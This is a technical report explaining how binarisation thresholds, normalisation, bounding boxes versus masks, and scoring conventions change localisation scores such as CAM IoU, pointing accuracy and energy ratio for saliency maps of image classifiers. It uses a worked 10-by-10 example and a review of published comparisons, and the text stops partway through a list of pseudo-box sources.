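# How threshold, bounding boxes and object count change localisation scores for saliency maps

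## How a saliency map is scored against an annotated object

A saliency map is an array that gives each pixel of an image a score for its importance to a model's output. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that scores an image for every class on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "fire hydrant". A saliency map for "dog" should show which parts of the image raised the dog score. Software usually draws the map as a coloured overlay on the image. Papers also call it a heatmap, an attention map or an attribution map.

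It is hard to judge a saliency map because nobody has a list of the pixels that a large network relied on. Researchers do have datasets in which people marked where the objects are, so a common test compares the map with those annotations. A map for "dog" scores well if it is high on the dog and low elsewhere. This measures localisation, which can differ from faithfulness (the degree to which a map shows what the model's output depends on) because a classifier may have used the background, as *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) points out.

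Three localisation scores are common. CAM IoU measures how much the highlighted region and the object overlap. Pointing accuracy is how often the map's highest pixel lands on the object, and the energy ratio is the share of the saliency that falls on it. *endoExplain* (Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco, 2026), an audit of colonoscopy classifiers, used all three. Each score also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the map or the model.

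### How a class activation map comes about

Many of the maps scored this way are class activation maps (CAMs). *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced them and was presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2016.

The method starts from a convolutional network, whose last convolutional layer outputs a stack of coarse grids. Each grid is a feature map: it has high values where one learned pattern (fur, say, or a wheel rim) appears in the image. The networks in the paper then average each feature map down to one number, multiply that number by a weight for the class, and add up the results to get the class score. Averaging and weighting are both linear, so the order doesn't matter. Do the weighting first, leave out the averaging, and the result is a grid instead of a number:

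$$M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(x,y)$$

Here $f_k(x,y)$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $(x,y)$, and $w_k^c$ is the weight connecting feature map $k$ to class $c$. The sum of $M_c$ over all positions equals the class score, up to a constant factor, so each cell holds that position's contribution to the score.

The grid is much coarser than the photograph. In Zhou and colleagues' versions of two standard networks, GoogLeNet and VGGnet, it has 14 by 14 cells, and software enlarges it to the size of the photograph before scoring.

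Plain CAM only works on networks that end with that averaging step. *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (Pham, 2023) describes methods that avoid this limit. Grad-CAM takes its weights from the gradients of the class score. Score-CAM masks the input image with each feature map in turn and takes its weights from how the class score changes. Both methods still add up weighted feature maps, but unlike plain CAM, they set negative values to zero.

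### Boxes, masks and a small example

Annotators record an object's position in one of two ways. A bounding box is an upright rectangle that can be stored as four numbers; the tight box is the smallest one that contains every visible pixel of the object. A pixel mask marks every pixel of the image as object or not object. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* that masks are more exact but expensive, and that many datasets have only boxes. Even a tight box nearly always includes some background, and a box around a bicycle includes a lot of it.

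One example small enough to check by hand is a 10 by 10 pixel saliency map for an image with one object. Four pixels have saliency 1.0, eight have 0.6, twelve have 0.3 and the other 76 have 0.05. The object covers 18 pixels, and its tight bounding box spans rows 2 to 6 and columns 2 to 6, an area of 25 pixels.

| Saliency | Whole map | Inside the box | Inside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
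| 0.6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 76 | 7 | 2 |
| Number of pixels | 100 | 25 | 18 |
| Sum of saliency | 16.2 | 10.95 | 10.1 |

The six 0.3 pixels outside the box all lie within one pixel of it. This map is fairly good because its peak is on the object and it spills over a little at the edges.

### Two quantities called IoU

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 when the regions coincide and 0 when they share no pixels. Papers on saliency maps apply it to two different pairs of regions and call both scores IoU.

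One version compares pixels with the annotation. Someone picks a binarisation threshold τ, and every pixel with saliency τ or more counts as highlighted. Write $s(p)$ for the saliency of pixel $p$, $H_\tau$ for the set of highlighted pixels and $A$ for the set of annotated pixels. Then

$$\text{CAM IoU}=\frac{|H_\tau\cap A|}{|H_\tau\cup A|},\qquad H_\tau=\{p: s(p)\ge\tau\}$$

With τ = 0.2, the example has 24 highlighted pixels, and 18 of them are in the box. The union is the box's 25 pixels plus the 6 highlighted pixels outside it, so CAM IoU is 18/31 = 0.581.

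*Grad-CAM++* (2017) uses this same calculation, dividing the number of highlighted pixels inside the box by the area of the box plus the number of highlighted pixels outside it. *Winsor-CAM* (2025) uses a segmentation mask instead of a box. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco also use masks, which outline polyps, but they highlight the top 20% of pixels in each map instead of applying a fixed threshold.

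The other version compares a box with a box, and it goes back to the original CAM paper. Zhou and colleagues tested their maps on the ImageNet localisation benchmark, where a system has to output a class and a rectangle, so they needed a way to get a rectangle out of a heatmap. They kept the pixels above 20% of the map's maximum, found the largest connected group among them, and drew the box that covers that group. Call that box $B_{\text{pred}}$ and the annotated one $B_{\text{ann}}$:

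$$\text{box IoU}=\frac{|B_{\text{pred}}\cap B_{\text{ann}}|}{|B_{\text{pred}}\cup B_{\text{ann}}|}$$

Most papers report the percentage of boxes that are correct, or the percentage that are wrong, rather than the IoU itself. A box counts as correct if its IoU reaches a criterion δ, usually 0.5. Zhou and colleagues got the error down to 37.1% on the test set without training on boxes, when the system could offer five classes per image. This was close to the 34.2% error of AlexNet, an older network that did train on boxes. *Region-CAM* (2025) still follows the same procedure, with the threshold at 35% of the maximum, and its stricter measure also requires the classifier's first guess at the class to be right. Choe and colleagues reasonably object to that requirement because it mixes classification errors into a measure of location, so they score only the map for the true class.

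The two IoUs can differ for the same map. Suppose the 24 highlighted pixels in the example form one connected group that reaches every edge of the annotated box. If the six pixels outside it are spread over all four sides, the drawn box is 7 by 7 and box IoU is 25/49 = 0.51. If three of them lie directly above the annotated box and three directly below, the drawn box is 7 by 5 and box IoU is 25/35 = 0.71. CAM IoU is 0.581 in both cases because it depends on how many highlighted pixels lie outside the annotated box, not on where they lie. Box IoU changes because a single pixel outside the annotated box can move a whole side of the drawn box outward.

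Counting boxes as right or wrong also loses information. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) gives the example of a 50% criterion, under which an IoU of 49.9% and an IoU of 1% both score zero. It also describes a case from CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, in which the reported accuracy is 98.45% but the IoU is only 73.12%, so the accuracy alone makes the dataset look solved when there is still room for improvement.

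This report follows Choe and colleagues in writing τ for the threshold on the map and δ for the overlap criterion, but *Grad-CAM++* uses δ for the threshold on the map. "IoU at 0.5", with no further detail, could therefore mean that the map was cut at half its maximum or that the overlap criterion was 0.5.

### Pointing accuracy

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, wanted to know whether a map picks out the right object in a crowded scene, and they didn't want the answer to depend on much post-processing. Their test, the pointing game, keeps only one pixel of the map. They take a class that is present in the image, compute the map for that class, and find its highest pixel. If that pixel lies on any annotated instance of the class (an instance is one individual object), they count a hit, and otherwise a miss. For each class,

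$$\text{pointing accuracy}=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}$$

and the overall score is the mean over classes. They used boxes as the annotation for one dataset, PASCAL VOC 2007, and masks for another, COCO, and in both they allowed a tolerance margin of 15 pixels round the object.

Each map is either a hit or a miss, so a percentage can only be calculated over a collection of maps. In the example, four pixels tie for the highest value, but all four are in the box, so the map is a hit whichever one the software picks.

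Some papers report the complement of pointing accuracy, which is the share of images in which the map's peak falls outside the object. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco measured this on 172 polyp images to which their classifier gave a score of at least 0.90. The peak fell outside the polyp in 50.6% of images with Grad-CAM and 4.1% with Eigen-CAM, another method in the family, so their pointing accuracies were 49.4% and 95.9%. The classifier and images were the same, so the whole gap comes from the mapping method.

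### Energy ratio

One pixel is not much to go on. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, extended the pointing game to the whole map and called the result the energy-based pointing game. They set every pixel inside the object's box to 1 and every pixel outside it to 0, multiply this pattern by the saliency map pixel by pixel, and add up what is left. That sum, divided by the sum over the entire map, is the energy ratio:

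$$\text{energy ratio}=\frac{\sum_{p\in A}s^+(p)}{\sum_{p}s^+(p)},\qquad s^+(p)=\max(s(p),0)$$

The $s^+$ matters only for maps with negative values. There is no threshold to choose, since every pixel counts in proportion to its saliency.

In the example, the box holds 10.95 of the total of 16.2, so the energy ratio is 0.676. Of the remaining 5.25, the six 0.3 pixels just outside the box contribute 1.8. The other 3.45 comes from 69 pixels at 0.05, which a viewer would hardly notice in an overlay.

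Wang and colleagues computed the score on 500 ImageNet images, excluding those in which the object fills more than half the frame or the class has more than one box. Their own method, Score-CAM, got 63.7% and Grad-CAM got 48.1%. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) reports the same ratio for 1,000 randomly selected ImageNet images, with each map rescaled to run from 0 to 1. There Grad-CAM got 47.76% and Score-CAM 51.14%, so Score-CAM's lead fell from more than 15 points to about 3. The images differed, and possibly the handling of the maps, so we can't tell from these figures which difference mattered. But they are reason enough not to assume that a method's energy ratio in one paper will hold in another.

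Wang and colleagues also wrote that segmentation labels would be more accurate than boxes for this purpose, but left this for future work. The following year, Arras and colleagues used pixel masks on computer-generated scenes of simple solids and called their version relevance mass accuracy. In support of it, they argued that IoU favours a map that covers the object's entire surface, while a classifier may well rely on only part of the object.

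If every pixel in the example is set to zero except the four at 1.0, the map still hits the box and its energy ratio rises to 1, but its CAM IoU falls to 4/25 = 0.16. Zhang and colleagues found a similar disagreement with real maps. They compared a plain version of their method with a contrastive one, which subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant". On GoogLeNet the contrastive version was better at the pointing game, with 85.1% against 79.3% on PASCAL VOC 2007. In box localisation on ImageNet it was far worse, with 57.0% of its boxes wrong against 38.7% for the plain version. They attribute this to the contrastive map usually highlighting only the most distinctive part of an object, which works for pointing but gives poor boxes. Neither score is wrong, so a claim of "better localisation" means little unless the reader knows which score the paper used.

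Papers still combine these metrics in different ways. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) reports both the pointing game and its energy-based version, but only for objects the model detected correctly, a choice that also affects the scores.

### The choices behind the three numbers

The example map scores 0.581 on CAM IoU, a hit on pointing and 0.676 on energy ratio. Getting there already took these choices:

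- The map keeps its original values. Its maximum is 1.0, so dividing by the maximum would change nothing, but a rescaling that also moves the minimum to zero would remove the 0.05 background. Choe and colleagues found both conventions in earlier work.
- The binarisation threshold is 0.2, and it affects only the first number.
- IoU compares highlighted pixels with the annotation, and no one draws a box round them.
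- The annotation is the tight box, although a mask of the same object exists.
- The peak has to fall inside the box itself, with no tolerance margin.
- The image contains one object of the class, with one box, and the map is the one for that class whether or not the classifier ranked it first.

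## How the binarisation threshold changes CAM IoU

The example map has a CAM IoU of 0.581 against its box when τ is 0.2, 0.480 when τ is 0.5, and 0.160 when τ is 0.8. The map, model and box are the same in all three cases, so two published IoUs are hard to compare unless we know the threshold used for each and whether it suited one kind of map better than another.

### From map to mask

Software enlarges the CAM's coarse grid to the size of the image, rescales its values and binarises them at the threshold τ before comparing the result with the annotation. The enlargement method also affects the score slightly. For Grad-CAM maps from the DenseNet121 network, *Winsor-CAM* reports a mean IoU of 39.0% with bilinear enlargement, which blends neighbouring cells, and 37.9% when each cell becomes a square of uniform value.

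The rescaling, or normalisation, is there because raw values differ a lot between images. A single raw cut-off could highlight all of one image and none of the next. There are two common ways to do it. Max normalisation divides by the map's highest value, and min-max normalisation also moves the lowest value to zero:

$$\bar s(p)=\frac{s(p)}{\max s},\qquad \hat s(p)=\frac{s(p)-\min s}{\max s-\min s}$$

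Thresholding at τ after min-max normalisation selects the same pixels as thresholding at $m+\tau(1-m)$ after max normalisation, where $m$ is the map's lowest value divided by its highest. The same τ therefore gives different cutoffs on the original map under the two normalisations, unless the lowest value is zero.

In the example $m$ is 0.05, so a min-max cut at τ = 0.28 falls at 0.316 on the original scale. This excludes the twelve pixels at 0.3, and IoU is 0.480. Max normalisation with the same τ includes them, and IoU is 0.581. Negative values, which plain CAM can produce, can widen the gap between the two normalisations. If the lowest value is minus half the highest, a min-max cut at 0.2 falls at −0.2 times the highest, so the mask includes pixels that lowered the class score.

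For a single map, this only relabels the thresholds, so the best IoU the map can reach is the same under either normalisation. But a benchmark usually applies one τ to thousands of maps. Since $m$ varies from map to map, the normalisation affects which maps are thresholded well.

Box IoU changes even more abruptly with τ, because the box encloses only the largest connected group of highlighted pixels. If a slightly lower τ joins two groups through a thin strip of pixels, the box expands to cover both.

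### When a lower threshold raises the score

Lowering τ adds pixels to the highlighted region and never removes any. Suppose the region and the annotation share $I$ pixels and together cover $U$ pixels, so that IoU is $I/U$. A lower threshold now adds $k$ pixels, and $a$ of them lie inside the annotation. Those $a$ pixels were in the union already, because the whole annotation is, so they enlarge only the overlap. The other $k-a$ pixels enlarge only the union. The new IoU is therefore

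$$\frac{I+a}{U+(k-a)}$$

Multiply out, and this is larger than $I/U$ exactly when

$$\frac{a}{k-a}>\frac{I}{U}$$

In words, a lower threshold helps if the ratio of right to wrong among the new pixels is higher than the current IoU. (If all the new pixels are inside the annotation, there is nothing to divide by, and IoU always rises.)

In the example, lowering the threshold τ first raises IoU and then reduces it. At τ = 0.8, only the four highest-valued pixels pass, and IoU is 4/25 = 0.160. Lowering τ to 0.5 adds eight pixels, all in the box, and IoU rises to 12/25 = 0.480. Lowering it to 0.2 adds six pixels in the box and six outside. The ratio of added pixels inside the box to those outside is 1, which is above 0.480, so IoU rises again, to 18/31 = 0.581. Lowering τ to 0.05 adds the remaining 76 pixels, seven in the box and 69 outside. The ratio is now about 0.10, which is below 0.581, so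 IoU falls to 25/100 = 0.250.

The second of those steps improved the score even though half of the new pixels were background. If $J$ is the current IoU, adding pixels raises it when more than $J/(1+J)$ of them are inside the annotation. That share is a third when $J$ is 0.5, about a seventh when $J$ is 0.16, and never more than a half. So a map that overlaps poorly with the object can gain from a lower threshold even when most of the added pixels are background.

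The rule covers only one step at a time. IoU can fall and then rise again, for instance when a patch of background is more salient than the fainter half of the object, so finding the best τ requires checking its whole range.

### Peaked maps and flat maps

Two maps with the same pixel order can need different thresholds. Squaring every value in the example makes the map more peaked, because every pixel except the top four moves towards zero. Taking square roots makes the map flatter. The pixel order is the same in all three versions, so thresholding them can only produce the same few masks, and the best IoU is 0.581 for each.

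| Map | Its four values | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.8 | Best IoU | Highest τ that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked (squares) | 1, 0.36, 0.09, 0.0025 | 0.480 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.581 | 0.09 |
| Original | 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 | 0.581 | 0.480 | 0.160 | 0.581 | 0.30 |
| Flat (square roots) | 1, 0.77, 0.55, 0.22 | 0.250 | 0.581 | 0.160 | 0.581 | 0.55 |

At τ = 0.2, the flat map has the lowest IoU of the three because even its background is above the threshold. At τ = 0.5, it has the highest, more than three times that of the peaked map. A new method that only took the square root of the map values would raise IoU from 0.480 to 0.581 at this threshold without adding any information about where the object is.

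This is a worry because researchers have often complained that CAM highlights only the most distinctive part of an object, and many later methods try to spread the saliency out. Spreading it over more of the object would be an improvement, but at a fixed τ this can look the same as raising the middling values relative to the peak, which only changes the scale.

### The cuts in use

There is no standard threshold, even in papers from 2025 and 2026. *Region-CAM* sets it at 35% of the maximum, and a study of radar images sets it at 45%. The colonoscopy audit keeps the top 20% of pixels, and *Winsor-CAM* adapts the threshold to each map. These are only four papers, but they show that a reader can't assume a default.

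In *A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell three kinds of ship and aircraft apart in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, then drew a box round the largest highlighted segment of each map. With the threshold at 45% of the maximum, the box looked right. At 30% it took in too much background, and at thresholds above 45% it covered only part of the target. When they tried three thresholds on several images, the best one varied a good deal. They judged this by eye on a few images and give no score over the test set, but the variation is what one would expect if some maps are more peaked than others. They suggest adjusting the threshold to each image in future work.

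Thresholding at a fixed percentile avoids the problem of peaked and flat maps because the mask depends only on how the pixels rank by value. The three maps in the table would therefore score the same. Wang and Farrahi (2023), in *Cascade Learning Localises Discriminant Features in Visual Scene Classification*, used this rule to compare two ways of training a network. They cut every map at the same percentile, so all masks had the same number of pixels, but they don't report which percentile they used.

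Keeping a fixed percentage of pixels, however, makes the mask cover the same share of every image. If the rule is "top 20%" and the object fills 5% of the frame, even a perfect map can't score above 0.25. Ties can also change the score. In the example, the top 20 pixels are the twelve highest plus eight of the twelve tied at 0.3, and IoU against the box ranges from 0.452 to 0.667 depending on which eight the software picks.

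Another option is to keep the highest-valued pixels until they hold a set share of the total saliency, such as 75%. In the original example, this keeps pixels down to 0.3 and gives an IoU of 0.581. In the peaked version, the selection stops sooner and IoU is 0.480. In the flat version, the faint background holds half of the total saliency, so reaching 75% requires including some background pixels. If all the tied pixels are included, IoU is 0.250. The rule also depends on the normalisation, because subtracting the minimum from every pixel changes their shares of the total.

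*Winsor-CAM* relies on Otsu's method, an old technique from image processing that picks a threshold from the map's own values. It tries each possible cut, which splits the pixels into a low group and a high group, and keeps the cut that makes

$$w_0\,w_1\,(\mu_0-\mu_1)^2$$

as large as possible. Here $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of pixels in the two groups and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are their mean values. Max and min-max normalisation only shift and stretch the values, so the choice between them doesn't affect which pixels Otsu's method selects. The argument for it in *Winsor-CAM* is that a fixed cut such as 0.5 presupposes a particular distribution of values, which real maps may not have, while Otsu's method imitates a person adjusting the threshold by hand. The comparison there applies it to every method, which is fair as far as it goes.

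Otsu's method isn't neutral between peaked and flat maps. It highlights 12 pixels on the original example (IoU 0.480), only the top 4 on the peaked version (0.160), and 24 on the flat version (0.581). It splits the values at a gap, and the widest gap need not be at the edge of the object. Using Otsu's method saves the researcher from choosing τ, but a saliency method can still raise or lower its IoU by how it spreads its values.

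Methods that share a threshold rule can also differ in other settings. Winsor-CAM has a parameter, *p*, that controls how strongly it damps the most influential network layers. Its headline IoU of 46.8%, against 39.0% for Grad-CAM, uses the *p* that scores best on each image, whereas Grad-CAM had no such per-image tuning. With the best single *p* for all images, Winsor-CAM reaches 44.5%, which is still above Grad-CAM but by a smaller margin.

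### How thresholds muddied comparisons up to 2019

The conference paper behind the journal article by Choe and colleagues appeared at CVPR in 2020. In it, Choe, Oh and colleagues, in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, asked how much of the progress since the original CAM came from better maps and how much from settings such as τ. They looked at five later methods, all of which change how the network trains:

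- HaS (hide-and-seek) hides random patches of the training images.
- ACoL and ADL erase the most active regions inside the network, so that it has to use others.
- SPG trains with rough object masks that it makes from its own activations.
- CutMix pastes patches from one training image into another.

The journal version by Choe and colleagues lists how each team normalised and thresholded its maps, according to both its paper and its published code.

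| Method | According to the paper | According to the code |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | max, 0.2 | max, 0.2 |
| HaS | as CAM, but τ depends on the network | as CAM |
| ACoL | as CAM | min-max, τ unknown |
| SPG | τ from a grid search | min-max, τ unknown |
| ADL | not discussed | min-max, 0.2, but τ depends on the network |
| CutMix | max, 0.15 | min-max, 0.15 |

For ACoL and CutMix, the normalisation described in the paper differs from the one in the code. Some choices were also informal; the HaS team, for example, picked its threshold after "observing a few qualitative results".

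For one photograph of a duck, the best τ is 0.15 for CAM, 0.25 for HaS and 0.35 for ACoL, so any single τ would put at least two of the methods at a disadvantage. The boxes drawn at those thresholds have IoUs of 0.73, 0.86 and 0.66 respectively. HaS and ACoL both spread the saliency over more of the duck's body than CAM does, but only HaS produces a better box.

To keep the choice of threshold from affecting the comparison, Choe and colleagues retrained CAM and the five later methods on three network architectures and three datasets: ImageNet, CUB (bird photographs), and a subset of OpenImages. For each method, they tried 30 random training settings and chose among them using the same small set of annotated images. They then scored each method at its own best threshold or, where they had masks, across all thresholds.

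Under these conditions, CAM averaged 63.8%, and HaS, the best of its successors, scored 0.2 points higher. Earlier papers had reported a rise from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

That difference can't all be attributed to τ. The older scores also counted a localisation as correct only if the classifier predicted the right class, and the teams used different amounts of annotation for tuning and different training schedules. Choe and colleagues name all of these as causes alongside thresholding and normalisation, but don't separate their contributions.

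They write that the best τ is "vastly different across data and architectures". Their published curves all use one architecture, ResNet, so the curves show differences between datasets and methods but not between architectures. The table above gives some indirect support for the claim about architectures, since two of the earlier teams found they had to change τ with the network.

The journal version also tests the normalisation. With min-max, CutMix averages 0.5 points below CAM. With max normalisation it averages 0.2 points above. Nearly all of this comes from the birds:

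| Average lead over CAM on CUB, in points | Min-max | Max |
|---|---|---|
| HaS | −1.9 | +0.5 |
| ACoL | −5.5 | −7.0 |
| SPG | −1.4 | +0.2 |
| ADL | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| CutMix | −1.0 | +1.1 |

Changing the normalisation moves three of the five methods from below CAM to above it, yet many papers mention this step only briefly or not at all. Choosing a better τ doesn't remove the effect, because these scores already cover every threshold. The scores pool the pixels of many images at each τ, and the two normalisations treat each image slightly differently, so the pooled result changes. Choe and colleagues correctly conclude that max normalisation leaves their overall finding intact, since no method improves much on CAM with either normalisation. But a lead of a point or less can depend on the normalisation, and leads of that size separated the competing methods.

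### Why plain CAMs are fragile

The finding that no method improved much on CAM covered methods from 2016 to 2019, and it no longer holds. *F-CAM* (Belharbi, Sarraf and colleagues, 2021) followed the same protocol and also scored each method at its best threshold, so a lucky choice of threshold can't explain the differences between methods. On CUB, averaged over three networks, plain CAM localised 63.9% of the birds. LayerCAM, a 2021 method that works on an already trained classifier, localised 78.6%, and CAM with the addition proposed in *F-CAM* localised 86.5%. Choe and colleagues had reported a higher figure for plain CAM, 68.8%, but the gains are large even against that.

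The threshold τ remains a problem, and Belharbi and colleagues explain why it affects plain CAM so badly. They plotted the distribution of values in the normalised maps and found a single peak near zero. They also plotted accuracy against τ and found that accuracy is good only in a narrow range near zero and falls to nothing as τ rises. The best threshold is therefore often very small, and a slight change in it can alter the result a lot.

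The marginal-pixel rule explains why a heap of values does this. When τ changes slightly, the number of pixels that enter or leave the mask depends on how many have values near τ. In the example, no pixel has a value between 0.05 and 0.3, so lowering τ from 0.3 to 0.06 changes nothing. Lowering it from 0.06 to 0.05 adds 76 pixels and reduces IoU from 0.581 to 0.250. With a plain CAM, the best threshold tends to lie on the slope of the heap, where every small change in τ adds or removes many pixels.

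F-CAM adds a decoder to the trained classifier, which enlarges the coarse map to full image size and classifies each pixel as object or background. To train the decoder, Belharbi and colleagues sample pixels at random from each CAM, labelling those above Otsu's threshold as object and those among the lowest values as background. Training also penalises uncertain outputs, which pushes values towards 0 or 1 and creates a second cluster near 1. Few pixels then lie between the two clusters, so τ can vary considerably within that range without relabelling many pixels, and in practice accuracy becomes much less sensitive to τ.

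They add that object size affects the distribution. Images with small objects contain more background, and so more values near zero. A method can therefore need different thresholds on two datasets even if it works equally well on both.

A very low threshold can also make the box hard to interpret, which a score doesn't measure. The box may include areas where the saliency is above τ but too faint to see in the overlay. A viewer then sees a small bright spot inside a large box and can't tell what the box is based on.

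### Seven methods at three thresholds

The evidence on rankings so far concerns boxes, or scores that cover all thresholds. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured how the ranking changes when pixel-level IoU uses a single τ. The model was a ResNet-18 that classifies close-up photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or not, and the annotations were masks of the lesions. Aksoy made maps of 500 test images with seven methods, scaled the maps from 0 to 1 and computed the mean IoU at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

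Four of the methods are versions of Integrated Gradients (IG), which adds up the gradients of the model's output as the input changes step by step from a blank image to the real one. XRAI sums such gradients over whole regions. LIME divides the image into patches, hides random sets of them and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. The seventh method is Grad-CAM. In the table, the rank is in brackets.

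| Method | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 (1) | 0.233 (1) | 0.148 (2) |
| SmoothGrad IG | 0.198 (2) | 0.110 (4) | 0.054 (4) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 (3) | 0.127 (3) | 0.067 (3) |
| LIME | 0.157 (4) | 0.157 (2) | 0.157 (1) |
| Guided IG | 0.151 (5) | 0.079 (5) | 0.041 (6) |
| Blur IG | 0.143 (6) | 0.079 (6) | 0.047 (5) |
| Vanilla IG | 0.090 (7) | 0.042 (7) | 0.020 (7) |

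LIME's IoU is 0.1565 at all three thresholds, but it ranks fourth at τ = 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7 because the other six methods' scores fall as τ rises. When τ rises from 0.3 to 0.7, XRAI keeps about half of its IoU, Grad-CAM about a third, and vanilla IG less than a quarter.

Aksoy attributes LIME's steadiness to its patches, each of which gets one value. But patches alone would still produce several levels, and IoU would change whenever τ passed one of them. The mean IoU over 500 images stays the same to four decimals, so hardly any pixels can have values between 0.3 and 0.7. The LIME maps in this test must have been nearly binary before thresholding.

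LIME ranks first at 0.7, but it leads XRAI by only 0.008, and Aksoy's significance tests don't cover this gap because they compare methods on a score that sweeps τ. LIME's move from fourth at 0.3 to second at 0.5 is easier to trust because the gaps are larger. It trails Grad-CAM by 0.029 at 0.3 and leads it by 0.030 at 0.5. Two researchers who binarised the same maps at these two thresholds would therefore disagree about which of the two methods finds lesions better. Aksoy tests only one dataset with a two-class task, so how far rankings move on other kinds of image is unknown.

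The effect is described much more strongly in the abstract, where the choice of threshold alters "rankings by over 200 percentage points". That can't be true of rankings, because a rank is a position from one to seven. To get the figure, Aksoy takes each method's AUC-IoU, the score that sweeps τ, subtracts the IoU at one threshold and divides the difference by that IoU. For vanilla IG the result is −32.9% at τ = 0.3 and +202.7% at τ = 0.7, a gap of 235.6 percentage points. The gap is so large mainly because the calculation at τ = 0.7 divides by an IoU of only 0.020. The IoU itself fell by 0.07 between the two thresholds. Vanilla IG has the largest swing of any method, but it ranks last at all three thresholds.

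## Scores that sweep or optimise the threshold

A fixed threshold can favour one method over another, so some groups give every method its best threshold, others combine the results from all thresholds, and others highlight exactly as many pixels as the object has. These scores no longer depend on an arbitrary τ, but they depend on other factors, such as the normalisation of the maps or the annotations used to set the threshold.

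### Giving each method its best threshold

The 2020 conference paper by Choe and colleagues introduced MaxBoxAcc, short for maximal box accuracy. The calculation has four steps:

1. Normalise every test map and pick a τ.
2. In each map, draw a box round the largest connected group of highlighted pixels.
3. Find the share of images in which this box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the annotated box.
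4. Repeat for other values of τ and keep the highest share.

In the journal version, Choe and colleagues replaced it with MaxBoxAccV2, for two reasons. The old score used only one overlap criterion, and keeping the largest group assumes that the object is large. The new one draws a box round every connected group and keeps the box that fits the annotation best (if the image has several annotated boxes, the best pair counts). It also averages over three criteria. With $N$ test images, and $\text{IoU}_n(\tau)$ for the best box IoU in image $n$,

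$$\text{BoxAccV2}(\tau,\delta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\text{IoU}_n(\tau)\ge\delta\big]$$

$$\text{MaxBoxAccV2}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{\delta\in\{0.3,\,0.5,\,0.7\}}\ \max_\tau\ \text{BoxAccV2}(\tau,\delta)$$

The bold 1 equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise.

A score that keeps the best-fitting box uses the annotation to choose the region as well as the threshold. A map with four separate bright patches scores well if any one of them fits the object, even though a user without the annotation wouldn't know which patch to trust.

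The position of the maximum in the formula also matters. All images share one τ, but each δ gets its own. Take three made-up images whose boxes have these IoUs:

| | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Image 2 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Image 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.66 |

For δ = 0.3 the best τ is 0.2, where all three boxes are correct. For δ = 0.5 it is 0.4, with two correct, and for δ = 0.7 it is 0.1, with one correct. MaxBoxAccV2 is therefore 67%, but using any one of these thresholds for all three values of δ gives an average of 44%. The gap is probably much smaller over thousands of images, but MaxBoxAccV2 can still be higher than the average from any single threshold.

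Switching from MaxBoxAcc to MaxBoxAccV2 can reverse a comparison between methods. In *MinMaxCAM*, Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021) list both scores as differences from plain CAM, taking the figures for earlier methods from Choe and colleagues. On the CUB bird photographs with the VGG16 network, ACoL is 1.2 points ahead of CAM by MaxBoxAcc but 6.3 points behind by MaxBoxAccV2. With ResNet50, it is 0.5 points behind by MaxBoxAcc but 3.5 ahead by MaxBoxAccV2. Their own method, which adjusts the class weights so that the map covers more of the object and less of the background, leads CAM on VGG16 by 12.8 points by MaxBoxAcc and 6.5 by MaxBoxAccV2. MaxBoxAccV2 changes both the overlap criteria and the choice of region, so we can't tell from these figures which change causes the reversals.

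*MinMaxCAM* describes both scores as "threshold-free", but the term is slightly loose because computing them involves a search over 100 values of τ. The spacing of these values can also matter, because plain CAM's best threshold often lies in a narrow range near zero, which a coarse grid may miss.

### Setting the threshold without the test boxes

Finding the best τ requires annotations of the test images. This is awkward in weakly supervised localisation, where a model that learned only from class labels is used to find objects. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Object Localization via Transformer with Implicit Spatial Calibration*, object that choosing the threshold with full supervision on the test set violates the principle of the task. They therefore evaluate on a separate set of bird photographs, which Choe and colleagues had collected for tuning. But they report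 MaxBoxAcc and MaxBoxAccV2, which are both calculated by choosing τ with the boxes of the images being scored, so their objection still applies. They also save the models that score best on these photographs. Their method leads an earlier one, TS-CAM, by 7.7 and 10.3 points in this test.

The images that Choe and colleagues held out for choosing training settings, ten per class for ImageNet, also have manual boxes or masks. Choices made on these images seem to carry over well to the test images, since the rankings of 30 training settings on the two sets have a correlation of about 0.93. However, anyone who has the held-out annotations could also train on them. When Choe and colleagues did so with a simple network, it averaged 72.3%, against 64.5% for CAM.

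*A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, by Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues, replaces the manual boxes on the held-out images with pseudo-boxes, which software draws. They try three sources:

- Selective Search merges neighbouring patches of the image into candidate objects and needs no training.
- A region proposal network (RPN) suggests boxes that probably contain an object of some kind. It learned this from manual boxes in other datasets.
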